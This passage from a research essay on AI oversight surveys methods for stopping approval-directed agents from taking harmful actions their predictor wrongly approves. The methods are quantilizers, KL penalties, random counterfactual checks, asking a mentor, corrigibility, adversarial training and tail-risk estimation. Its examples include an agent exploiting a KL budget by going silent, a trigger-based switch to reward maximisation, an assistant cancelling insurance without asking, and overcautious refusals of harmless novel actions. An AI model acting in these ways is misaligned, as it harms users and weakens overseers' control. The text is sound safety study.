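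The researchers also prove that the method works in a simplified setting where the reward model is exactly right about familiar features and wrong only about unfamiliar ones. If the misleading part of the score varies as much as true quality and is unrelated to it, plain best-of-N achieves about 71% of the possible improvement, however many candidates it considers. With a suitable penalty, the share approaches 100%. But the proof doesn't cover harmful actions that resemble approved ones, because it assumes no errors on familiar features.

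### Sampling from ordinary actions

An agent that picks the most typical answer barely uses predicted approval. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, a compromise between imitation and maximisation. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Taylor was worried about agents whose goals leave out something their operators care about. For example, the goal of an agent told to make money on the stock market might not include avoiding a crash.

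A quantilizer starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a trusted person might take. It ranks them by score and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. If ordinary behaviour includes an action with probability $D(a)$, the quantilizer takes it with probability at most $D(a)/q$. So if a share $p$ of ordinary actions is harmful,

$$P(\text{quantilizer takes a harmful action}) \le \frac{p}{q}.$$

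The limit holds however wrong the scores are, and it doesn't require an estimate of uncertainty. Suppose one in 1,000 ordinary actions is harmful and the predictor mistakenly gives it the highest score. An agent that maximises over all actions always takes it. A quantilizer with $q = 10\%$ takes it 1% of the time, and one with $q = 1\%$ takes it 10% of the time.

Lower risk means giving up some improvement. If scores are accurate and follow a bell curve, the top 10% of actions average 1.75 standard deviations better than the mean action, the top 1% average 2.67, and the best of 1,000 averages 3.24.

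Best-of-N has a similar limit, because it can choose a harmful action only if one is among its N candidates. The chance of that is at most N times the probability that any single candidate is harmful.

These limits are useful only if harm is rare in ordinary behaviour. If 5% of ordinary actions are harmful and the predictor overrates them, a quantilizer with $q = 10\%$ could do harm half the time. *When to use quantilization* therefore assumes that the scores account for mistakes people often make, since a teacher should remember to penalise common errors even if they may forget rare disasters. This assumption is doubtful for a predictor trained on quick permission clicks, because people often approve dangerous commands without noticing the danger.

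The limit also weakens if the agent applies the rule separately at each step. With $q = 10\%$, each step can become up to ten times as likely as in ordinary behaviour, so a harmful five-step plan could become up to 100,000 times as likely. Applying the rule to whole plans avoids this, but the agent then needs a trusted distribution over whole plans.

### Staying close to trusted behaviour

Developers more often use a KL penalty to keep a language model near its original behaviour during reinforcement learning. If a trusted person would never take an action, any agent at a finite KL divergence from that person would never take it either. In practice, however, the penalty only keeps the agent close to a learned imitation of people. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that the difference between the imitation and real people matters most in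 novel situations.

Suppose a trusted person never deletes backups, but an imitation trained on that person's behaviour gives deletion a small probability because the training data doesn't rule it out. The imitation is close to the person, and an agent that deletes backups equally rarely is close to the imitation. But the agent's KL divergence from the person is infinite, because the agent sometimes does something the person never would.

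Cohen and colleagues show that an agent can exploit such leftover probabilities on a large scale. They consider an ideal imitator that gives some weight to every computer program that could have produced the trusted behaviour, with more weight for shorter programs. Take any program that matches the trusted people so far. It has a variant that copies them until a certain event happens for the first time, such as an email to the White House, and maximises reward from then on. Until the event, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data can separate them. If describing the event and the new behaviour takes $\Delta$ extra bits, then

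$$\frac{\text{weight of the variant}}{\text{weight of the original}} \ge 2^{-\Delta}.$$

If $\Delta$ is 20, the variant keeps at least about a millionth of the original's weight. An agent can switch to the variant's behaviour after the event with a total KL divergence of at most about 20 bits, even if it then maximises reward for years. More training data helps only by making it harder to find simple events that have never happened, and the researchers prove that this difficulty grows extremely slowly.

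The researchers also tested a simpler version of the problem with Mixtral, a language model from 2023. An agent played a teacher talking to a student and earned more reward the more positive the student's replies sounded. Mixtral wrote the student's lines and was also the model the agent had to stay close to. They gave the agent a fixed KL budget for each conversation. A budget of 10 nats is enough for the agent to reliably do something that Mixtral would do about once in 22,000 conversations.

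The agent learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and an empty reply received a neutral score of 0.5. Going silent used much of the budget at the start, but staying silent used very little, because Mixtral had learned to continue simple patterns. GPT-3.5 judged the original model's conversations better than the agent's 85% of the time with a budget of 10 and 89% with a budget of 20. In longer conversations the agent was silent at least as often, even though its average divergence per word was smaller, so developers who watch only the average could miss the change.

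This failure was silly rather than dangerous, and its cause was a badly chosen reward, not a mistaken prediction of approval. The experiment also doesn't show that high-reward behaviour is generally simple, which is a premise of the theoretical argument. But it is good evidence that a strict budget can permit behaviour that the people in the training data would almost never show. An agent could exploit this if its approval predictor overrated some simple, unusual behaviour.

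Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator that keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three models give deletion probabilities of 3%, 1% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%. The probabilities then add up to less than 100%, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks for help. As long as the set includes an accurate model of the person, requiring an agent to stay close to this imitator is at least as strict as requiring it to stay close to the person. Nobody knows how to compute this imitator for a large language model. The researchers think an ensemble might be a step in the right direction but hesitate to rely on one where a catastrophe is possible.

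Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that keeping a model close to its original behaviour can backfire. They first trained three versions of a 14-billion-parameter language model directly on comparisons, each with a different strength of the term that keeps the model close. They then trained each version further against an ensemble of three reward models, and measured how far the ensemble's score outpaced accuracy on GSM8K questions.

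| Strength of the term | Damage from over-optimisation | Disagreement among reward models | Distance of answers from reward models' training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 | About 0.175 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 | In between |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 | About 0.163 |

The most conservative version suffered the most damage. Its answers were slightly closer to the reward models' training data, but the reward models disagreed about them more. If that pattern is real, a penalty based on disagreement and one based on distance from the training data could rank the same answers differently.

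The evidence for a paradox is weak, though. With only three settings, the damage would rise in order one time in six by chance. The damage measure counts only periods when the score was ahead of accuracy, relative to their starting values, but the score was behind for most of the training. Sahoo and colleagues attribute the damage to a loss of variety in the conservative model's answers, but they measured almost the same variety in all three versions. In their derivation, variety also increases with the strength of the term, which is the opposite of what their explanation requires. The result is a reason to test conservative training before relying on it, but not to think that it usually makes things worse.

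### Familiar harm, shared errors and lost ideas

An uncertainty penalty can make a household assistant more cautious about the wrong action. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, $\lambda$ is 2, and the overseer would approve of booking the usual table through a Portuguese app but not of cancelling the home insurance. The predictor gives the cancellation 0.95 with an uncertainty of 0.02, because it uses a familiar button on a familiar page. It gives the booking 0.80 with an uncertainty of 0.20. The penalty lowers the cancellation's score only to 0.91, so the assistant still goes ahead with it, but lowers the booking's score to 0.40, so the assistant wrongly refuses it.

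Limits based on ordinary behaviour have the same weakness. Programmers often force-push, so a distribution of their actions includes many force-pushes. A quantilizer that samples from this distribution could therefore force-push in a project where the user had not agreed to it. Making the distribution depend on the circumstances helps only if the model behind it has learned which circumstances matter.

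Disagreement among models also doesn't reveal errors they all share. Suppose an action's true value is 0.3, every model overrates it by about 0.4, and their individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.05. The average score is 0.7, and with $\lambda = 2$ the penalised score is 0.6, which is still a false approval. Catching it would take a $\lambda$ above 4, which would also block many good actions. Reward models trained on the same ratings can easily share an error. In the robot feeding task, almost every example showed the spoon approaching from the front, so all the models in an ensemble could have learned the same wrong measure of distance. Ensembles that share one language model to save computation probably share more errors than models trained separately. Yu and colleagues cite a finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

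Agreement within an ensemble could be especially misleading when its models revert to a constant. If every model falls back on its training average, all of them might give an unrecognised action a 97% chance of approval, and their near-perfect agreement would not show that the prediction is reliable. A penalty based on the reward model's internal signals might work better here because it doesn't depend on the final scores.

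The uncertainty estimate can be wrong too, and an agent that maximises a penalised score tends to choose actions for which that estimate is too low. The caution experiment hardly tested this, because the agent only chose among answers a language model had written in the ordinary way. A step-by-step search like the one Kwa and colleagues ran could find ways to lower the penalty while raising the score.

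Caution also makes an agent reject good new ideas. A cautious predictor trained on human play would have given AlphaGo's Move 37 a low score, because human players almost never choose such a move. An agent gets no ratings for the unfamiliar actions it avoids, so those actions stay unfamiliar unless the overseer rates them some other way.

Whether the predictor should refuse every novel action depends on how often it would otherwise wrongly approve them. Suppose 500 of 10,000 proposed actions are novel, 20 of those 500 are harmful, and each harmful action is as bad as 100 needless refusals. If the predictor would miss 17% of the harmful ones, refusing every novel action prevents harm equal to about 340 needless refusals but causes about 480. If it would miss half, refusing them all prevents harm equal to 1,000. Developers would need a separate error rate for novel actions to decide whether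 to refuse them all, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has reported one for its permission classifier.

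## Can the overseer be consulted before the first harmful approval?

An agent can avoid a harmful action it has never tried if it asks its overseer first. The overseer has time to judge only a tiny share of the agent's actions, so the agent needs a rule for when to ask. If it asks only when the approval predictor is uncertain, it won't ask when the predictor is confident but wrong.

### Consulting at random

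Christiano's human in the counterfactual loop, described on Arbital, consults the overseer at random. Whenever the system needs feedback on an action, it flips a coin that comes up heads 0.001% of the time. On heads, a human receives the relevant context and gives feedback, possibly long after the decision. Either way, the system predicts what the human would say if the coin came up heads, and acts on that prediction. Because consultations are so rare, one person can oversee many machines and still spend hours on a single case.

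The coin's main purpose is to supply training data. A predictor trained on a fixed batch of ratings becomes outdated as the agent's behaviour changes, as probably happened in Pong when the researchers stopped collecting comparisons early. In Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano points out that labelling a random sample of the system's real decisions prevents this. The system chooses its action before anyone knows whether a human will check it. As long as it can't predict the coin, the checked actions can't differ systematically from the unchecked ones. If a robot starts spinning its arm to earn a high score, spinning will be as common in the sample as in the robot's behaviour.

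Let $\ell_t$ be the harm done by action $t$, let $c_t$ be 1 if the coin comes up heads and 0 otherwise, and let $p$ be the probability of heads. Because the coin is independent of the action,

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\frac{1}{p}\sum_t c_t\,\ell_t\Bigr] = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \ell_t\Bigr].$$

Scaling up the harm found in the checked actions therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the total harm. Christiano concludes that a system that behaves well on its training data must also behave well in use.

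This is true of average behaviour, but it doesn't protect against the first mistake of a new kind. Each instance of a new harmful action has a one in 100,000 chance of being checked, so the agent takes that action about 100,000 times, on average, before the overseer first sees it. There is a 90% chance that the first 10,000 instances all go unchecked.

Suppose 1,000 copies of a household assistant each take 1,000 actions a day, and one action in 10,000 is a wrongly approved cancellation of a home insurance policy. The assistants cancel 100 policies a day, but the overseer reviews only about ten actions a day, so the first cancellation turns up in the reviews after 1,000 days on average. Until then, the overseer would correctly conclude from the reviews that the assistants are almost always right.

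Checking 1% of actions would reduce the average number of harmful actions from 100,000 to 100, but the overseer would have to review 10,000 actions a day. Even then, the system acts before the overseer answers, so the check reveals the problem only after the harm is done. If the system did wait, it would avoid only the harmful actions that happened to be checked.

One correction may not be enough either. Saunders and colleagues' Blocker needed 120 examples of catastrophes in Pong. At Christiano's rate, an agent would take about 12 million harmful actions before the overseer had checked 120 of them. A predictor built on a large language model could probably learn from far fewer examples, perhaps even one.

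An essay about the same scheme, *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, warns that a system built with current methods might perform very badly while it adjusts to a change. It also recommends that the system's prediction not influence the label in any way. This seems wise for approval, since an overseer who sees "97% likely to approve" may just agree.

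Christiano accepts that a weak predictor will make mistakes that a person in the loop would have caught. He suggests recording the circumstances of real decisions and testing whether the AI or a person better predicts what careful deliberation would conclude. An AI that did better on this test might be the better judge overall but could still make a rare and disastrous mistake that no person would make.

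### Asking a mentor about unfamiliar cases

The essay *reliable prediction* proposes using predictions of human answers only where they are likely to be reliable. In other cases, the agent could ask a human before acting.

An agent can't always learn safely without outside help. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues illustrate this in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which without trying one.

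An earlier paper examines when a mentor's help is enough: Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, consider an agent that faces $T$ rounds. In each round it sees an input $x_t$ and either takes an action $y_t$ or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. Every action has some chance $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ of avoiding catastrophe in that round, which the agent never observes. Its aim is to maximise the chance of getting through every round,

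$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t).$$

The agent's regret is the mentor's value of this product minus the agent's. The researchers want both the total regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks the mentor to approach zero as $T$ grows. An agent that achieves this is nearly as safe as its mentor, so the mentor has to be safe.

Their main assumption is that advice about one case remains fairly good in similar cases. If $\pi^m(x)$ is the mentor's action for input $x$, then for any other input $x'$

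$$\bigl|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\bigr| \le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert .$$

The constant $L$ limits how quickly advice can become dangerous as the cases become less similar.

This assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an agent asks the mentor for help in a share of rounds that shrinks toward zero, there are situations where it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor would never cause one. They divide the possible inputs into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and the agent learns nothing about the other sections from an answer about one.

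Suppose there are a million rounds and 10,000 sections, $L$ is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. The agent never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections, so it has to guess in about 900,000 rounds and guesses wrong in about 450,000. The average risk from a wrong guess is one in 40,000, but the chance of surviving all of them is about one in 77,000.

The researchers can guarantee safety if the mentor's behaviour follows some rule from a known family that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are recoverable. Their algorithm asks the mentor in randomly chosen rounds and gives less weight to rules that predicted the wrong answer. In the other rounds, it picks a rule, favouring those with more weight, and finds the most similar past case in which the mentor took the action that rule recommends. If even that case is too different from the current one, it asks the mentor. Learning the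 rule makes mistakes rare, and the similarity check limits how dangerous each one can be.

If $n$ numbers describe each input, the regret shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$, which is slow when $n$ is large. The share of rounds with a random question is $T^{-1/(4n+2)}$ under the paper's settings:

| Numbers describing each input | Share of random questions in a run of a million rounds | Length of run needed to reduce the share to 1% |
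|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $10^{12}$ rounds |
| 10 | 72% | $10^{84}$ rounds |

The result shows that an agent can in principle learn safely from a mentor, but it gives little indication of how often a practical system would have to consult the mentor.

It also depends heavily on how the agent measures similarity. The researchers suggest that an out-of-distribution detector could do this, but one that compared only buttons and pages, not consequences, would let the assistant cancel the home insurance without asking. If a safe use of an action is at a distance of 0.01 from one certain to be catastrophic, $L$ is at least 100, and the bound on regret grows in proportion to $L$.

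The later paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the guarantee from safety to reward. The agent acts in an environment with no resets, where some mistakes are permanent and the same situation may never recur. Its average reward per step still approaches the mentor's, while the share of steps on which it asks the mentor for help falls towards zero.

The comparison starts the agent and the mentor from the same situation. Some earlier guarantees instead compare the agent with how well the mentor would do from wherever the agent has ended up. By that standard, an agent that has already ruined everything counts as successful, because the mentor could do no better from there.

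### Expecting the worst of anything unprecedented

The reward guarantee in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) has this weakness, but the paper also has a separate safety guarantee. Its idealised agent begins with a set of world-models, which must include the true one. Each model predicts the observations and rewards that would follow any course of action. The agent assigns each model a probability and updates it with experience. It then takes the most probable models until their probabilities add up to at least $\beta$, such as 95%, and chooses the plan whose lowest expected reward under any of those models is highest.

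The agent decides whether to hand over to a mentor by sampling a world-model and a model of the mentor according to their probabilities, then calculating how much reward the mentor would get. The mentor chooses the next action if this reward exceeds the agent's worst-case reward by more than a random margin, or if the agent's worst-case reward is zero whatever it does. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position, and that the chance of handing over falls to zero.

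The safety guarantee concerns events that have never happened. For any such event $E$ that isn't too hard to compute, the set includes a model that agrees with the true one until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No experience can count against this model before $E$ happens. Cohen and colleagues later used a similar construction to show that an imitator can't rule out a sudden switch to dangerous behaviour. Here it makes the agent safer, because an agent that prepares for the worst will avoid causing $E$. The probability that the agent ever causes $E$ for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

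$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)},$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the initial probability of the true model and $c_E$ is the initial probability of the variant divided by that of the true model. If $w(\mu)$ is one in a million and $c_E$ is one in 1,000, keeping this probability below 1% requires $\beta$ to be about 99.999999999%. A long period in which the mentor makes all the decisions would in practice raise $w(\mu)$, so a lower $\beta$ would be enough.

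This guarantee comes closer than the others to preventing the first harmful approval, because nobody has to describe the harm in advance or even recognise it immediately. But the agent is just as cautious about harmless events that have no precedent. A household assistant built this way might leave the task to its owner the first time it needed to book a restaurant through a Portuguese app or cancel an insurance policy.

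A precedent can also weaken the protection. Suppose the owner once cancelled a policy after buying a better one. The event "an insurance policy is cancelled" then has a precedent. "The home is left uninsured" still has none, but if it takes longer to describe, its $c_E$ is probably smaller and the guarantee is weaker.

Cohen and Hutter give no practical algorithm for a capable agent of this kind. The calculations are feasible only for very simple sets of models, and the results on reward and handing over hold only in the long run. They hope practical approximations will keep some of the benefits.

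### Who decides whether to ask?

Asking the overseer is one of an approval-directed agent's possible actions, so the agent asks only if the predictor rates asking above the other actions.

This example uses the earlier payoffs (1 for an approved action, −4 for a rejected one and 0 for abstaining) and assumes that asking subtracts 0.1 from the payoff and that the agent follows the answer. If the predicted probability of approval is $p$, the expected payoff is $p-0.1$ for asking and $5p-4$ for acting without asking. The agent therefore abstains when $p$ is below 10%, asks when it is between 10% and 97.5%, and acts without asking when it is above 97.5%.

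Now suppose the overseer would certainly reject cancelling the home insurance, but the predictor gives it a 99% chance of approval. The agent calculates that acting is worth 0.95 and asking is worth 0.89, so it cancels the policy without asking. Acting is actually worth −4, and asking would have been worth −0.1. The agent relied on the same wrong prediction to decide whether to ask, so asking seemed unnecessary.

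Christiano's coin avoids this circularity because the flip doesn't depend on the predictor's confidence. Plaut and colleagues' similarity check also avoids it, but only if the similarity measure doesn't share the predictor's blind spots.

The overseer's ratings can also discourage the assistant from acting without asking. Christiano recommends rating risky behaviour badly even when it turns out well, and an overseer could do the same for failing to ask. For example, the owner could give 0 to any change the assistant makes to an insurance policy without permission, even a change the owner would have wanted. To predict this rating, the assistant needs to know only that the action affects an insurance policy, not whether the change is a good idea. The assistant would also have many more bad ratings to learn from. If one in 100 of these changes is harmful, giving 0 to all of them produces 100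 times as many bad ratings as giving 0 only to the harmful ones.

The rule leads to more unnecessary questions, and an owner who gets too many may start approving out of habit. It also protects only against kinds of action that somebody thought to include.

### Does accepting correction fix the predictor?

*Corrigibility* (Christiano, 2017) makes a broader argument for optimism. Christiano calls an agent corrigible if it helps people notice and correct its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. He argues that even an agent with only a rough idea of its overseer's preferences should be able to predict that the overseer doesn't want to be lied to, wants the agent to turn off when somebody presses the off button, and would like the agent to understand those preferences more accurately.

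A roughly corrigible agent would therefore help to make itself more corrigible, and would try to do the same for any AI system it built. Christiano calls this a "broad basin of attraction". Developers would only have to get close enough to corrigibility for this process to correct the remaining errors.

Whether reporting to the overseer helps with a mistaken approval depends on what else the predictor gets wrong. Suppose the assistant wrongly predicts that its owner would approve of cancelling the insurance, but correctly predicts that the owner wants a weekly list of cancelled contracts. The owner then finds out within a week, rather than after years of random checks. But if the predictor mistook the cancellation for routine tidying, the assistant might also leave the policy off the list. Even a perfect list arrives after the policy has been cancelled, so the owner's correction can only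 prevent later mistakes.

Christiano says much the same. He mostly discusses situations like those in training and sets aside the predictor's reliability. He writes that learned corrigibility "is not itself an adequate protection against failures of robustness/reliability", and he considers the most plausible remedy to be adversarial training, training on cases chosen to make the system fail. In a comment on Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), he agreed that nobody had defined corrigibility precisely or had a training method they believed would ensure it.

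In an exchange about well-meaning AI systems that make catastrophic decisions without consulting anyone, Wei Dai questioned whether a system could safely learn when to ask. Christiano expected that simple arguments about irreversibility and the use of resources would usually be enough. It takes little judgement to see that a permanently binding agreement is a big decision, even if deciding whether to sign it is hard. He thought a system that could make such agreements but not see their importance would have strangely uneven abilities.

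Dai didn't find this implausible. Christiano's design combines machine learning with a method of breaking hard questions into small pieces, and Dai argued that if either part were weak in some area, the whole system would be weak there too. Auto mode's misses give this argument some support, since the classifier usually recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to.

Another objection is that the process depends on engineers who can understand problems and design fixes. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* argues that this feedback from engineers disappears when a system's circumstances change greatly. That is also when an approval predictor is most likely to be wrong. More recent work, such as *Corrigibility Transformation*, constructs goals that give an agent no reason to resist updates. This would make correction easier once somebody noticed a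 mistake.

### Rating invented actions

The overseer can also rate actions that no agent has taken. For example, reading a description of an assistant cancelling an insurance policy does no harm, and the overseer's rating can be added to the training data before the assistant gets access to any real policies.

Christiano's model of learning with catastrophes is an extreme version of this idea. A judge can say whether any record of observations and actions is catastrophic, including an invented one. In principle, developers could therefore run the agent in every possible situation, add each catastrophic record to its training data with a reward of −1, and repeat until they find no more. If the learner is competent, the final agent never causes a catastrophe. But there are far too many situations to search. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows $10^{60}$ strings of 20 words.

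In adversarial training, a second program, the adversary, searches for situations in which the agent fails. In Christiano's version, the adversary gets a fixed number of attempts before each real task. If it succeeds, the failure goes into the agent's training data and the attempts start again. The hope is that if the adversary can't cause a catastrophe, the real world won't either. Christiano doesn't think the method can work on its own, but he expects it can be combined with others.

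*Online Learning 2*, an essay about an idea of Jessica Taylor's, explains how much a good guess about which inputs are dangerous can help a tester find failures. If an agent fails on one in a million ordinary inputs, a tester who samples ordinary inputs needs about a million of them, on average, to see one failure. The tester could instead sample from a guess about which inputs are dangerous. If the guess gives each failing input at least a tenth of the probability it has among failures on ordinary inputs, at least one test in ten will find a failure on average.

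The essay calls this condition a "grain of truth". It has to hold for every version of the agent that training might produce, and the essay acknowledges that a guess that meets it may be very hard to find. If the agent fails on insurance, a guess that leaves out insurance entirely doesn't meet the condition.

Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested adversarial training on language models in 2022. Ziegler describes the experiment in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote the next one. The researchers counted any new injury to a character as a catastrophe. A classifier checked each sentence, and the language model kept writing new ones until the classifier accepted one.

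Contractors tried to write passages that described an injury but got past the classifier. They could see its exact score, so they knew when they were getting closer. To get more examples, the researchers used GPT-3 to reword known ones, and people checked the rewordings that the classifier had accepted. The researchers added the confirmed failures to the training data.

Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing". Adversarial training made the classifier somewhat harder to fool with the kinds of attack it had trained on, but Ziegler thought other kinds would probably still work. The training didn't measurably improve reliability on ordinary text. More encouragingly, filtering out injuries had little effect on the quality of the stories, so the classifier wasn't just rejecting everything interesting.

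This is a fairly direct test of whether invented examples can prepare a judge for harm it hasn't met, and they did so only partly. The experiment used language models from 2022, so newer ones might do better and could also invent a wider range of attacks. But the experiment covered one kind of harm that the researchers had chosen in advance, whereas an approval predictor may face kinds that nobody has thought of.

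### What a clean test record proves

Suppose testers eventually stop finding failures. If an agent's true failure rate is $q$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ random tests is $(1-q)^n$. This falls to 5% when

$$q \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

so $n$ clean tests show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. After 3,000 clean tests, the rate could still be one in 1,000, and an assistant that takes 1,000 actions a day could do something harmful every day.

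Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure. If an overseer spent three hours on each, as Christiano imagines Hugh doing, the tests would take about 4,500 years of full-time work. Quicker ratings might not be the considered judgements that the predictor is supposed to match.

The bound applies only if the tests are a random sample of what the agent will actually do. Even a random sample can miss rare kinds of action. If one action in 2,000 involves insurance, there is a 22% chance that 3,000 random tests include none. If the developer has left out insurance altogether, the tests put no limit on the failure rate for insurance actions.

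Adversarial tests aren't a random sample either, so the $3/n$ bound doesn't apply to them. Three thousand failed attacks by a skilled adversary may be much better evidence of safety than 3,000 ordinary tests, but nobody can turn them into a failure rate without knowing what the adversary overlooked.

Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes attempts to estimate the probability of failures that no test has found. The methods approximate the pattern of signals in one layer of a network, work out how the next layer would transform it, and repeat this layer by layer until the output. A final component, the catastrophe detector, flags harmful outputs.

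For example, suppose the detector responds only when 20 internal features are all active, and each is active for one input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is $(1/100)^{20}$, or $10^{-40}$, and no feasible number of tests could confirm a probability that low. But if the same inputs activate all 20 features, the probability is one in 100.

The researchers give a simple example of such an estimate failing badly. A network computes a complicated yes-or-no value, computes it again and checks whether the two results match. They always match, but a method that discards information about how the network produced the first result treats the two as unrelated and estimates a 50% chance that they match. In the experiments described, the group's methods had not outperformed importance sampling, which tests suspected dangerous inputs more often and then corrects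 for the oversampling.

To apply these methods to approval, developers would also need a detector that recognises when the overseer would object, which is itself an approval predictor. The Alignment Research Center suggests using a weaker, trusted AI system as the detector, giving it more time, and letting it question the stronger system and flag anything it doesn't understand. This could help if the detector and the predictor make different mistakes, but it would do little about mistakes they share.

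The estimate also depends on the range of inputs that developers supply. They can widen that range by adding noise or by having another AI system modify ordinary cases, but they may still miss the situations that matter. A simpler precaution is to record which kinds of action the overseer has rated and require the agent to ask before taking any other kind. If nobody has rated an insurance action, the assistant would have to ask before cancelling a policy for the first time, however confident the predictor was. This works only if the cancellation is classified as an insurance action and not as just another subscription cancellation.
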